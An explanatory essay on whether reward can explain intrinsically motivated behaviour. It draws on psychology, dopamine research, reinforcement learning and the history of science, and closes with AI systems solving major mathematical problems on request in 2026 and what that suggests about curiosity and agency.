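# Whether reward can explain motives pursued for their own sake, and how such motives would be recognised in AI

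## What it means to act for its own sake, and what counts as a reward

Psychologists call motivation intrinsic when a person or animal does something for its own sake rather than for a further result. Examples include a child taking a clock apart, a rat exploring an unfamiliar maze, and a mathematician spending years on a problem with no known use. In the middle of the twentieth century, the leading theories of learning had trouble explaining exploration and play, because they held that animals act to get food, water or relief from pain, or things they have come to associate with these. From the early 1990s, computer scientists also used the idea, building learning programs that receive a reward for novelty or surprise as well as for success at a task.

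If rewarding a program for novelty makes it explore, perhaps people and animals also explore for a reward that nobody sees. A program that explores without being told to may have goals of its own, or its designers may simply have rewarded exploration. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers use the words "intrinsic" and "reward" in several senses.

### Two senses of "intrinsic"

Psychologists usually define intrinsic motivation by the purpose of an activity. Ryan and Deci (2000), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations*, define it as doing an activity "for its inherent satisfactions rather than for some separable consequence". The opposite is instrumental motivation, such as acting for a grade, a salary or a parent's approval.

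Engineers often use "intrinsic" to mean that the reward arises inside the agent, not that the activity is done for its own sake. Oudeyer and Kaplan's *How can we define intrinsic motivation?* distinguishes the two senses with the example of a child doing homework. If the child works to escape punishment, the motive is external and the homework is a means. If the child works because good marks will help in getting a dreamed-of job, the motive is internal, but the homework is still a means. Only a child who enjoys a maths problem as much as a video game is intrinsically motivated. An internally motivated activity can also serve an intrinsically motivated one, as when a child who dislikes cycling rides to the court to play tennis, which the child loves for its own sake.

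A reward signal inside an animal or a program does not show that it acts for the activity's own sake, since hunger is internal too. Barto and Şimşek write in *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems* that in one sense "all reward is intrinsic", because an animal's own brain generates every reward signal it gets. That is true, but this sense of "intrinsic" does not distinguish play from eating.

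The definition by purpose also has a weakness. Someone who does crosswords for enjoyment gets enjoyment from them, and a sceptic can call that enjoyment a separable consequence, which would mean that no motive is intrinsic. Oudeyer and Kaplan accept that the definition can be circular. They prefer a criterion from the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, under which a motive is intrinsic if it depends mainly on comparing pieces of information (how novel, surprising or complex a situation is), whatever the information is about. A search for surprises would therefore be intrinsically motivated, but a search for water would not. Engineers can measure such comparisons, but the criterion seems too narrow for people, since someone who dances for the feel of the movement is not obviously comparing information.

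Agency, roughly the capacity to act on one's own goals and to adapt when the means to them change, does not require intrinsic motivation. Ryan and Deci describe a student who does her homework because she believes it is valuable for her chosen career. Her motive is instrumental, but she endorses it and feels that she chose it. It is harder to say whether intrinsic motivation can exist without agency, and the answer depends on how agency is defined.

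### Five things called reward

In everyday speech, and in most animal experiments, a reward is an object or event. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, follows the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz in using "reward" for things that bring an individual back for more, such as a food pellet, and "reward signal" for what the brain produces in response. The review *Reward prediction error in learning-related behaviors* uses a wider definition, which includes any situation or activity that promotes learning or approach. By that definition, a puzzle that a monkey keeps returning to is a reward, so returning to it could never count as unrewarded behaviour. When experimenters report unrewarded behaviour, they mean that they gave no extrinsic reward, such as food, pay or praise.

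A reward object and the brain's reward signal can each occur without the other. The best-studied signal involves dopamine, a chemical messenger. When monkeys learn that a light precedes a drop of juice, many of their dopamine neurons at first fire when the juice arrives. After training, they fire at the light and no longer respond to the expected juice. If the juice fails to come, their firing drops below its normal rate. The neurons thus track reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received or newly expected and the reward expected before. Schultz (2024), in *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, adds that monkeys and rodents repeat behaviour that excites these neurons, even when an electrode or a flash of light produces the excitation without any reward object.

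In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn by trial and error, reward is a number. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action, then receives a reward and finds itself in a new state. Its rule for picking actions is its policy, and learning adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time. The reward function determines how much reward the agent receives at each step. For a chess program, it might give 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. The mathematics does not depend on where the function comes from. Barto warns that the "agent" in this scheme is only the part of an animal or robot that learns from reward, not the whole. The part that issues the reward counts as environment even when it is in the same brain, so the theory can handle a reward for novelty as easily as one for food.

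Language models first learn from another signal, prediction error. A neural network reads enormous amounts of text and estimates at each point what comes next, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual continuation more probable. The resulting base model has not yet been trained on rewards, and it can continue a story about an inquisitive scientist as readily as one about a bored clerk. Post-training then turns it into an assistant with a fairly stable persona, the character it presents to users. Developers typically start by training it on examples of good answers. The model then produces its own answers, and a scorer grades them. The scorer can be a second model trained on people's comparisons of answers, or a program that checks a calculation or runs code. The algorithm uses the grades to make high-scoring answers more likely.

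During training, the reward goes to the training algorithm, and the model need not see it. A deployed language model normally receives no reward while it acts, because no scorer is running and its weights stay fixed. This is true both when it fills in a spreadsheet and when it starts discussing philosophy unprompted, so the absence of reward at the time doesn't distinguish the two.

Economists, finally, speak of utility, which an observer assigns. Haas's *Reinforcement learning* contrasts two ways of understanding it. In neoclassical economics, people choose *as if* they maximised some inner value, and the value is mainly a device of the theory. Neuroeconomists hold that the brain actually computes such values. They infer the values from a person's choices, then look for neural activity that rises and falls with them. Suppose a monkey gives up juice for a look through a window. An observer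 can always say that the view had more utility than the juice, but this only restates the choice until someone finds the quantity in the animal. Similarly, the reward hypothesis, which claims that all goals can be described as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal, can describe behaviour without identifying its cause.

### Why reward learners do unrewarded things

A reinforcement learner does not chase the next reward. It tries to maximise its return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counted for less:

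G = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + ...

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ the reward at the second, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. When γ is 0, only the next reward matters, and the closer γ is to 1, the more weight the agent gives to later rewards.

With γ = 0.9, a task that gives no reward for nine steps and a reward of 1 at the tenth has a return of 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, at the first step. If the agent could instead collect 0.3 immediately and stop, it would do better to decline and go through the nine unrewarded steps. With γ = 0.8, the return from the task is only about 0.13, so the agent should take the 0.3.

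The agent finds this out by learning a value for each state, which is an estimate of the return from there on. All its estimates start at zero. When it first reaches the reward, the prediction error is 1, and the state just before the reward takes on a value of 1 if the agent corrects its estimate in full. On the next run, arriving in that state brings no reward but produces an error of 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, which strengthens the step that led there. Over further runs, the value spreads backwards until the first state has a value of 0.39. Barto says that a rise in predicted return itself acts as a reward. Haas gives the example of grinding coffee beans, which is hardly rewarding but has value because it leads to a cup of coffee.

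Any far-sighted reward learner will act without immediate reward. If the reward comes only at the tenth step, an observer who leaves after the ninth will have seen the agent work steadily without one. To rule out delayed reward as the explanation, an experimenter has to know whether the behaviour ever led to a reward in that individual's past and, if it did, whether the behaviour continues after the rewards stop.

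### Which rewards are intrinsic?

Designers of learning programs use numbers as rewards, and they generally call a reward intrinsic if the agent computes it itself, for example from how much it has just learned. But they disagree about exactly which rewards count as intrinsic. Singh et al. (2010) called the computational meaning of intrinsic motivation "murky and controversial", and it has not become much clearer. Barto and Şimşek call a reward extrinsic if it serves one problem, such as a reward for winning at backgammon, and intrinsic if it helps with many, such as a reward for surprise.

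A more recent paper, *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues, 2026), proposes a mathematical test. A reward is extrinsic if it depends only on the state and the action, and intrinsic if it also depends on the agent's own policy. By this test, sugar in the mouth is extrinsic, and so is electrical stimulation of the brain's reward circuits, even though it is internal. The paper's example of an intrinsic reward is −log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. An action the agent takes once in a hundred times gives a reward of about 4.6, and one it takes half the time gives about 0.7, so the reward shrinks as an action becomes a habit.

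Moreno-Bote and colleagues also reverse the standard view that curiosity is a means to more food and safety later. They treat food and safety as means to keep a varied life going. They illustrate this with a simulated four-legged "ant", which ended up only running to the right when rewarded for speed in that direction, but walked, turned, rotated and jumped when rewarded for variety of action. This demonstrates well that the choice of reward shapes how varied behaviour becomes. It does not show that varied behaviour needs no reward, since the ant was maximising a reward in both cases.

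### Three levels of explanation

A kitten's chasing a piece of string can be explained in at least three ways. The chase may be triggering a reward signal in its brain now. The kitten may have learned to find chasing rewarding because earlier chases ended in food. Or evolution may have produced the reward signal because kittens that liked chasing became better hunters and left more offspring. The same three levels of explanation apply to an AI system, with training as its learning history and its designers' choices in place of evolution.

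Barto points out that a reward learned by association loses its power unless the original reward sometimes follows it, whereas the chance to explore stays rewarding without such reinforcement. Children also begin to explore very soon after birth, before they have had much opportunity to connect exploring with being fed. Barto concludes that curiosity is a product of evolution and does not derive from hunger or thirst within a lifetime. An activity becomes rewarding to a species because it has predicted reproductive success, much as a sight or sound becomes rewarding to an animal because it has predicted food. Barto therefore treats the difference between extrinsic and intrinsic reward as one of degree, since eating affects survival directly and play affects it through a long and uncertain chain of causes.

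People often confuse levels of explanation. Play helped the kitten's ancestors survive, but that does not mean the kitten plays in order to survive. Ryan and Deci make the same point about exploration and play in general, which have clear benefits that do not appear to be the animal's reason for doing them. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and infer a mechanism from a person's reasons. "She does it for its own sake" describes her reasons but leaves open whether a reward signal in the brain sustains the behaviour. The evidence on that is still thin. In *On what motivates us*, Morris, Grehl and colleagues (2022) consider intrinsically and extrinsically motivated behaviour computationally similar, because both aim at more reward and less punishment, but find the neural mechanisms of intrinsically motivated behaviour poorly understood.

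The mechanism may also not be a reward. Some stimuli trigger fixed patterns of behaviour in animals. The psychologist Edward Tolman thought that rats learn the layout of a maze whether or not anything rewards them for it. A base model can write like a curious person because curious people wrote some of the text it learned from.

### The questions to ask of each case

When a behaviour is apparently unrewarded, we first need to establish which reward was absent. The absence of food is a much weaker finding than the absence of a reward signal in the brain. For a deployed language model, the absence of a reward during use does not show whether training rewarded the behaviour.

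The next question is what mechanism researchers found producing the behaviour, and at which level. A recorded dopamine response or a line in a program's reward function counts as such a finding, but a utility that an observer inferred from the choices does not.

Agency depends more on whether an individual has a goal that it keeps pursuing by other means when the usual ones fail than on whether it has a built-in reward for novelty. People presumably have a similar reward and are still agents, and lacking one would not be enough to make something an agent.

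## Human discoveries made without a practical aim

The best-known case for curiosity as the source of great discoveries is *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge* (Flexner, 1939), an essay by the American educator Abraham Flexner, founding director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Flexner argued that most of the great discoveries that eventually benefited humanity came from people who wanted only to satisfy their curiosity. The idea remains popular. Robbert Dijkgraaf, a later director of the Institute, reissued the essay with one of his own, and the book's summary gives the argument as "no quantum mechanics, no computer chips".

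The claim that a discovery was made without a practical aim can mean that the discoverers sought no practical use, that they sought nothing for themselves (such as money, promotion or fame), or that no reward of any kind drove them. Flexner argues at length that they sought no practical use, but says much less about personal gain. He writes that people take up such work because it brings them "greater satisfactions than are otherwise obtainable", and never claims that it is unrewarded.

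### Radio, dyes and sour vats

Flexner once asked George Eastman, the founder of Kodak, to name the most useful worker in science. Eastman chose Guglielmo Marconi, the radio pioneer. Flexner replied that Marconi had added only the last technical detail to the work of two physicists, James Clerk Maxwell and Heinrich Hertz.

In 1831 Michael Faraday found that a changing magnetic field drives a current through a wire. Maxwell built on this work in equations he published in 1865, in which a changing electric field also produces a magnetic one. The two fields can therefore regenerate each other and travel through empty space as a wave. Maxwell calculated the wave's speed from electrical measurements and got roughly the speed of light. In 1887 and 1888 Hertz made such waves with an electric spark and detected them across a room with a loop of wire, where a much smaller spark jumped a gap. Flexner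 says that neither Maxwell nor Hertz thought about whether this work would be useful.

Flexner is surely right that Maxwell was not aiming at radio, since nobody had yet detected the waves it depends on. But Flexner also says that Faraday was never interested in utility, and that is false. Faraday advised on lighthouses for almost thirty years. In the 1820s he also spent years trying, without much success, to make better glass for optical instruments. In 1845 he used a piece of that glass to discover that magnetism affects polarised light, one of the discoveries Flexner cites. Maxwell helped to fix the standard unit of electrical resistance, which the telegraph industry needed, and he remarked in the preface to his *Treatise on Electricity and Magnetism* (1873) that telegraphy had given accurate electrical measurement a commercial value. Neither man was looking for radio, but practical work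 supplied some of their materials and measurements.

Flexner's story about Paul Ehrlich is a better example of work done with nothing to gain. As a medical student in Strasbourg in the 1870s, Ehrlich neglected his dissections and covered his desk with spots of dye. When his professor, Wilhelm von Waldeyer, asked what he was doing, Ehrlich answered "Ich probiere", which Flexner translates as "I am trying" or "I am just fooling". Some dyes colour one kind of cell but not others, and Ehrlich went on to develop the stains that doctors use to tell blood cells apart. A fellow student used Ehrlich's methods to stain bacteria.

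Ehrlich had no reputation to protect yet, and ignoring the set course can't have helped his chances of a degree. But the evidence for his state of mind is a memoir by a professor who knew how Ehrlich's career had turned out. Ehrlich also later took up a definite practical aim, treating syphilis, and kept at it until he found salvarsan, a drug that worked.

Louis Pasteur fits Flexner's claim less well. Flexner lists him among the scientists who, he says, would never have made their discoveries if they had been preoccupied with usefulness. But he also describes how Pasteur worked on the problems of French vineyards and breweries and drew far-reaching theory from them. Much of Pasteur's work on fermentation began in Lille in the 1850s, when a local manufacturer asked for help with vats of beet juice that were turning sour instead of producing alcohol. Using a microscope, Pasteur found that the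 sour vats contained different microbes from the good ones. The idea that particular microbes cause particular changes later helped to establish the germ theory of disease.

Flexner also says that mathematicians developed probability theory to make sense of gambling, and that Frederick Banting was working on a practical problem when he discovered insulin. So a practical aim does not prevent a great discovery. It doesn't rule out curiosity either, since Pasteur may have wanted both to save the manufacturer's alcohol and to know what was happening in the vats.

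### The wish for recognition

A scientist with no interest in practical use may still want the credit. *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957), by the sociologist Robert Merton, examines historical disputes over who discovered something first, which have been common among the most eminent scientists. Isaac Newton fought Robert Hooke over optics and gravitation, and Gottfried Leibniz over the calculus. Newton was president of the Royal Society when it set up a committee to settle the dispute with Leibniz, and he packed the committee with supporters and wrote much of the report himself.

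Merton attributed disputes over who made a discovery first to science as an institution, which values originality above almost everything else and rewards it with recognition. Scientists give their findings away by publishing them and keep only the credit. He rejected vanity as the explanation because modest people got into these disputes too, as did bystanders who had nothing to gain. But scientists are also expected to be humble, so many feel uneasy about wanting credit and tend to play down that desire. If Merton is right, we should expect scientists to say that only curiosity drives them, whether or not it is true.

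Some of Flexner's heroes cared about credit. In 1832 Faraday left a sealed letter with the Royal Society describing his idea that magnetic effects spread like waves, so that he could claim priority if experiments confirmed it. Flexner also mentions the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss, who kept his work on non-Euclidean geometry to himself for decades. Yet when the young János Bolyai published similar results, Gauss wrote to Bolyai's father that he could not praise them, because that would be praising himself.

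Merton's evidence comes from priority disputes, so it leaves out people who never took part in one. Henry Cavendish, a rich and very shy eighteenth-century chemist and physicist, left most of his electrical experiments unpublished. Maxwell edited them about a century later, and they showed that Cavendish had anticipated laws now named after other people. Neither money nor fame can easily explain those experiments. Cavendish may still have found them deeply satisfying, so his case is evidence against personal gain as the motive but doesn't rule out an internal reward.

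### The missing failures

Flexner picked his examples from among the successes, and a list of successes cannot show that curiosity works better than other motives. Suppose that 900 scientists follow their curiosity and 100 work on practical problems, and that 1 in 100 of the curious scientists makes a great discovery, compared with 3 in 100 of the practical ones. The curious group then makes nine great discoveries and the practical group makes three. Three-quarters of the great discoveries come from curiosity, as Flexner would say, although each practical scientist was three times as likely to make one. These numbers are invented, but nothing in Flexner's essay rules them out.

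Flexner knew that most free inquiry leads nowhere. He admits that it will support some "harmless cranks" and that the waste "looks prodigious", but he thinks the benefits of a field like bacteriology far outweigh the waste. He doesn't try to count the failures. Successful careers can include such failures too. Newton, whom Flexner names as a model of curiosity, spent decades on alchemy and got very little out of it.

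Even if curiosity led someone to a discovery, another person with a different motive might have made it soon afterwards. In a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton proposed that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", which several people make independently or would have made. Flexner accepts this for Marconi, whom he calls inevitable. But the British physicist Oliver Lodge was also producing electromagnetic waves in 1888, so Hertz may have been nearly as replaceable. On this view, a discoverer's motive explains why that person was working on the problem, but it explains much less about why the discovery was made.

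### Evidence from working scientists

Studies of ordinary scientists avoid part of the selection problem because they include people who discovered little. One approach is to ask what scientists will give up to do science. If they value it for more than the pay, employers who let them do more of it should be able to pay less. Comparing salaries across people can hide this effect, because the most able researchers tend to get offers with both more money and more freedom.

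Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, compared different job offers made to the same postdoctoral biologist. Many of the biologists in the sample had received several offers before accepting one. For a given biologist, the offers that allowed more participation in science, such as publishing one's results, tended to come with lower pay. The pattern also held among non-academic jobs alone, but it depended heavily on comparing offers made to the same person.

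Biologists' willingness to give up pay for the right to publish is good evidence that scientists value something besides salary. It is much weaker evidence that they do science for its own sake. Publishing brings recognition and helps with getting the next job, so these biologists may be investing in their careers.

Sauermann and Cohen (2010), in *What Makes Them Tick?*, asked about motives directly, using a US government survey of 1,707 people with doctorates who did research or development for companies. In 2001 the respondents rated the importance of seven features of a job on a scale from 1 to 4. In 2003 they reported how many US patent applications had named them as inventors over the previous five years. The respondents averaged 3.66 applications, but 40% had none.

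Sauermann and Cohen found that people who cared more about intellectual challenge and independence applied for more patents. After they allowed for differences in such things as training, experience and type of work, an increase of one standard deviation in this motive (0.45 points on the scale) went with 19% more applications. The same increase in the importance of salary, also one standard deviation, went with 15.9% more. There was almost no correlation (0.01) between caring about challenge and caring about salary.

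The link between motives and patents hardly changed when working hours were taken into account, so longer hours explain little of it. This was true even though the predicted number of patent applications was 87% higher at 59 hours a week than at 40. Sauermann and Cohen infer that motives mainly affect how people work, for example which projects they choose or how hard they concentrate, but they did not measure either directly.

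These results are limited evidence about great discoveries, since many patents cover minor improvements. Nearly everyone rated challenge highly (the average was 3.75 out of 4), which left few people who cared little about challenge for comparison. Before any adjustment, the correlation between valuing challenge and patenting was just 0.05. The five years of patenting also began before the respondents rated their motives, so success could have shaped the ratings. Sauermann and Cohen checked for this and found that patenting did not predict changes in people's motives between the two surveys. A more serious gap is that the seven features did not include recognition, the reward that Merton considered central.

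Funding rules offer another way to study the question, because they change the rewards that scientists face. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared two American funders of biologists. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) typically funds a specific project for three to five years and is reluctant to renew a grant after failure. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) funds a person, usually for five years at first, lets that person change direction, and is lenient at the first review.

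The study followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. The comparison group came from 393 winners of early-career prizes, most of whom depended on NIH grants. HHMI picks exceptional people, so Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to the prize winners who had looked most like HHMI appointees beforehand. By their preferred estimate, the HHMI programme raised a scientist's output of papers by 39% and of papers in the most-cited 1% by 96%. HHMI scientists also failed more often, publishing 35% more papers that did worse than their least-cited work from before the appointment. Their topics became more novel.

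The study counts flops as well as hits, so it deals with the selection problem better than any list of famous discoveries. It cannot fully separate the effect of the rules from that of HHMI's generous budgets and prestige, and the scientists were not assigned to their funders at random. Still, both hits and flops increased, as we would expect if the scientists were taking bigger risks.

HHMI still rewards success, but later. The second review is much more sensitive to performance than the first, and under the theory behind the study, early failure should be tolerated and long-term success rewarded. Azoulay told MIT News that a researcher "has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished". The same logic applies to the return in reinforcement learning. A project that takes four years to produce a result is worth little to someone who will lose the laboratory after three. With a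 longer horizon, a scientist who cares only about success will also explore, and may look from outside like someone driven by pure curiosity.

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two but thought the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. The NIH awarded the grant and urged him to drop the third project. Capecchi put nearly all his effort into it anyway, knowing that failure would end his funding. It worked within four years, and he shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2007. Azoulay and colleagues, who tell this story, warn that it may not be typical. It is still a clear example of agency, because Capecchi kept his goal when the usual way of funding it was closed and found another way to fund it. He would have shown just as much agency if his aim had been to win the Nobel Prize.

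### Why the reward is hard to identify

A biochemist might work late for years on a protein that interests nobody else. She may expect recognition once her colleagues see why it matters, or she may look forward to understanding its behaviour. Staying late may have become a habit that no longer depends on what it brings her, or she may like belonging to a group that does so. Any of these motives would lead us to expect long hours, reluctance to change topic and little interest in a better-paid job elsewhere.

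In principle, one could tell the explanations apart by removing the possible rewards one at a time. If a rival publishes the answer first, the biochemist loses the credit but can still read the paper and understand the protein. If she mainly wanted to understand it, she should be at least partly pleased. If she moves to an empty laboratory and keeps the same hours, company was not the reason. In practice, such events change several things at once. When a rival publishes first, she also loses the pleasure of working out the answer herself, and possibly her next grant.

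Asking the biochemist about her motives does not solve the problem. Sauermann and Cohen point out that people who earn little from their inventions may come to say that money never mattered to them, and that success may give people a taste for challenge. Accounts of famous discoveries are more prone to these distortions because most date from after the discovery. Even an honest and accurate answer would give only the biochemist's reasons, not the mechanism in her brain.

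Reward could still motivate scientists even though most discoveries take a long time. If understanding is rewarding, the steps that lead to it could gain value too, as they do in a reinforcement learner, from finding a promising clue back to sitting down at the bench. This would explain how a rare moment of insight could sustain a scientist through years of work, though nobody has shown that this is what happens.

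### The pleasure of explaining

The psychologist Alison Gopnik has proposed that the satisfaction of finding an explanation is a reward of this kind. The 2000 book chapter *Explanation as Orgasm and the Drive for Causal Understanding* suggests that this satisfaction is related to building theories as orgasm is related to reproduction. The commentary *Explanations as orgasms* describes two feelings, a "hmm" of curiosity that starts the search for an explanation and an agreeable "aha" that comes with finding one.

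As with the kitten's play, the evolutionary benefit of a behaviour need not be the individual's reason for it. People often have sex without wanting children, and a child may want an explanation only for the satisfaction it brings, even if that satisfaction evolved because children who sought explanations learned more. *The Development of Children's Causal Explanations* suggests this learning benefit as one possible reason why a drive to explain evolved. If that is correct, an evolved reward would have helped motivate Maxwell even if he sought neither practical use nor fame.

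In *The development of human causal learning and reasoning*, Goddu and Gopnik (2024) explain that explanations would have been worth seeking because each possible cause of a problem suggests something to do about it. If a door won't open, you might check whether you have the wrong key, or jiggle the knob in case the lock is sticking. An animal motivated to find causes would therefore have more ways to change its surroundings, including some it had no use for yet.

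To test the proposal, researchers would first have to show that explanations themselves are rewarding, apart from the praise or practical help that often comes with them. They could answer a child's "why" with a real explanation, with an equally friendly reply that explains nothing, or with praise for asking. If the child wants an explanation, only the first answer should end the questions. With adults, they could look for a reward signal in the brain when someone comes to understand something useless that nobody else will hear about.

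False explanations would be another test. If the feeling is the reward, a wrong explanation that seems right should satisfy people as much as a correct one and end their search just as effectively. If people find only useful or accurate explanations satisfying, the comparison with sex fails, because sexual pleasure does not depend on conception.

Researchers would also need to show that the reward is for explanations in particular. *Explanation-Seeking Curiosity in Childhood* (Liquin and Lombrozo, 2020) defines curiosity about explanations as a drive state with a feeling attached, but says it is not yet clear how it differs from curiosity about facts or names. A general reward for learning might account for all of these. *Explanations as orgasms* agrees that the feelings matter, especially in childhood, but finds it implausible that children build and revise theories as scientists do. If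 they don't, the "aha" feeling could be real without being the reward for a special theory-building system.

The claim that the reward evolved is the hardest part to test. By the time children are old enough to ask why, finding things out has brought them help, attention and praise for years, and any of these could have taught them to enjoy explanations.

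## Mathematical discoveries that AI made on request in 2026

In 2026, AI systems solved some of the best-known open problems in mathematics because people told them to. Records exist of who chose each problem and how the work was set, which historians rarely have for a human scientist. These discoveries are therefore a good test of the claim that a great discovery needs an intrinsically motivated solver. Flexner made the weaker claim that curiosity had led to most great discoveries.

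### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether the equations allow a smoothly moving fluid to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* recounts that in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the speed can grow without limit, even if the only outside force on the fluid is smooth.

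OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company's researchers heard a rumour on 1 September that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They then tried a powerful new model, still in training, on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. They ran many copies of it as agents, which could run code, read a stored version of the internet and send messages to others in their group. For the Navier–Stokes problem, they asked some groups to prove that a fluid's motion always stays smooth, and others to prove that it can break down.

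The researchers also set some easier problems, including a similar question about fluids without viscosity (internal friction), which nearly 100 agents answered in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the new solution to build on. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to share the most useful ideas from each group with the others. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents had started. Writing and verifying the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, took another 17 hours. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

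### Four thousand problems

In October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts by an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most results came from one prompt to one agent. They took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

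Few of these results are as famous as Navier–Stokes, but they are a cleaner test of the claim, because in most cases nobody steered the agent after the first prompt. OpenAI also disclosed that it had tried 4,000 problems, whereas Flexner never counted the failures. If each group of results corresponds to one problem, the model made progress on about 9% of the problems. No group of curious mathematicians worked on the same problems for comparison, so we can't tell from the release whether curiosity would have helped.

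### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that certain zeros of the Riemann zeta function all lie on one line. This would imply a tight limit on how much the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. In August 2026 an Anthropic employee asked the company's model Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude failed, but it raised the share of these zeros proven to lie on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%.

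Nobody had asked for that result, but an unplanned discovery need not come from curiosity. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a similar discovery, made while trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at around the age of 11. He wrote down the differences between successive cubes (7, 19, 37, 61), then the differences between those (12, 18, 24), and saw that they rose in equal steps. His attempt to prove the theorem failed, but it led him to a general rule about differences of powers. Gowers and Claude both made an unplanned discovery while working on someone else's problem, but Gowers was captivated by the problem and spent "happy hours playing around" with the differences, while Claude was carrying out a request.

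On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis. Alpöge had been interested in the problem since he was a student, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). He says he guided the search from a simpler setting, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports checking all 175,187 files and finding no errors.

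The Riemann proof is weaker evidence than the Navier–Stokes proof that discovery doesn't require curiosity, because Alpöge cared about the problem and guided the work. The same is true of the disproof of the Jacobian conjecture, which Alpöge produced in July with Claude Fable 5. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that a fellow mathematician, Akhil Mathew, had suggested that problem. Still, the Riemann proof suggests that one party can supply the curiosity and another some of the decisive ideas.

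### Where the motive came from

The motive for the Navier–Stokes work came from people, and much of it was instrumental. OpenAI wanted to evaluate its model and to inform the world about the pace of AI progress. Competition probably mattered too, since the effort began with a rumour about rivals. OpenAI later learned that the rumour was about Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. They had solved a problem about fluids without viscosity, not Navier–Stokes. Before it knew this, OpenAI had offered to recognise their priority in a joint announcement. The company does not intend to claim the prize. It did share the concern with coming first that Merton described, but here the concern was the company's and not the solver's.

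The agents received no money or fame. They probably received no reward signal for the work either, although the model was still in training and OpenAI switched the agents to a newer version partway through. The most likely explanation for their work is that post-training had rewarded the model for correct answers, which *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) describes as a common practice. This is an inference, because OpenAI's announcement does not describe the rewards used in training. The training might also have included a reward for exploring, or the model might have learned something like curiosity from the writing of curious mathematicians.

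The results show that a solver can take up a great problem for reasons other than curiosity. These agents worked on Navier–Stokes because their prompts told them to. But mathematicians, not AI systems, had posed the famous problems and had come to regard them as important, often over many decades. Even in AI research, where AI systems now propose and test some of their own ideas, people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026).

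The solutions also depend on earlier work by people with various motives. Anthropic says that Claude's August result drew on decades of research by mathematicians. To show that mathematics does not need curiosity at all, an AI system with nothing like curiosity would have to pose a new question that mathematicians came to consider important. Even then, the system would have been trained on the work of curious people.

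The evidence for agency is limited. Thousands of agents coordinated their work for days, which takes some ability to adjust how they pursue a goal. But OpenAI's agents changed problems when the researchers reassigned them, whereas Capecchi kept working on his gene project after his funder urged him to drop it. The agents may have had no way to refuse, so their compliance doesn't show that they lacked preferences, but it does mean that the episode gives no evidence that they had goals of their own.

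### Solving as a proxy for understanding

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can solve major problems but say solving is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn them. The medallists fear that companies will mass-produce answers and that nobody will discuss and simplify the ideas behind them. More than 7,000 people had signed the declaration within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026).

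The Riemann proof supports part of their worry. Alpöge released it without an explanatory paper, and a computer could confirm every line before mathematicians understood the argument. Rubinstein's guide to the proof had reached 265 pages by 22 November, but it still reduced the hypothesis to thirteen statements that it did not fully prove. But Rubinstein wrote the guide with the help of three AI systems and had a first version of 164 pages the day after the announcement, so AI may speed up explaining proofs as well as finding them.

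Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December for a talk on the proof. They could no longer win credit for solving the problem, so many presumably came to find out why the hypothesis is true. Some may also have come because they were worried about their profession.

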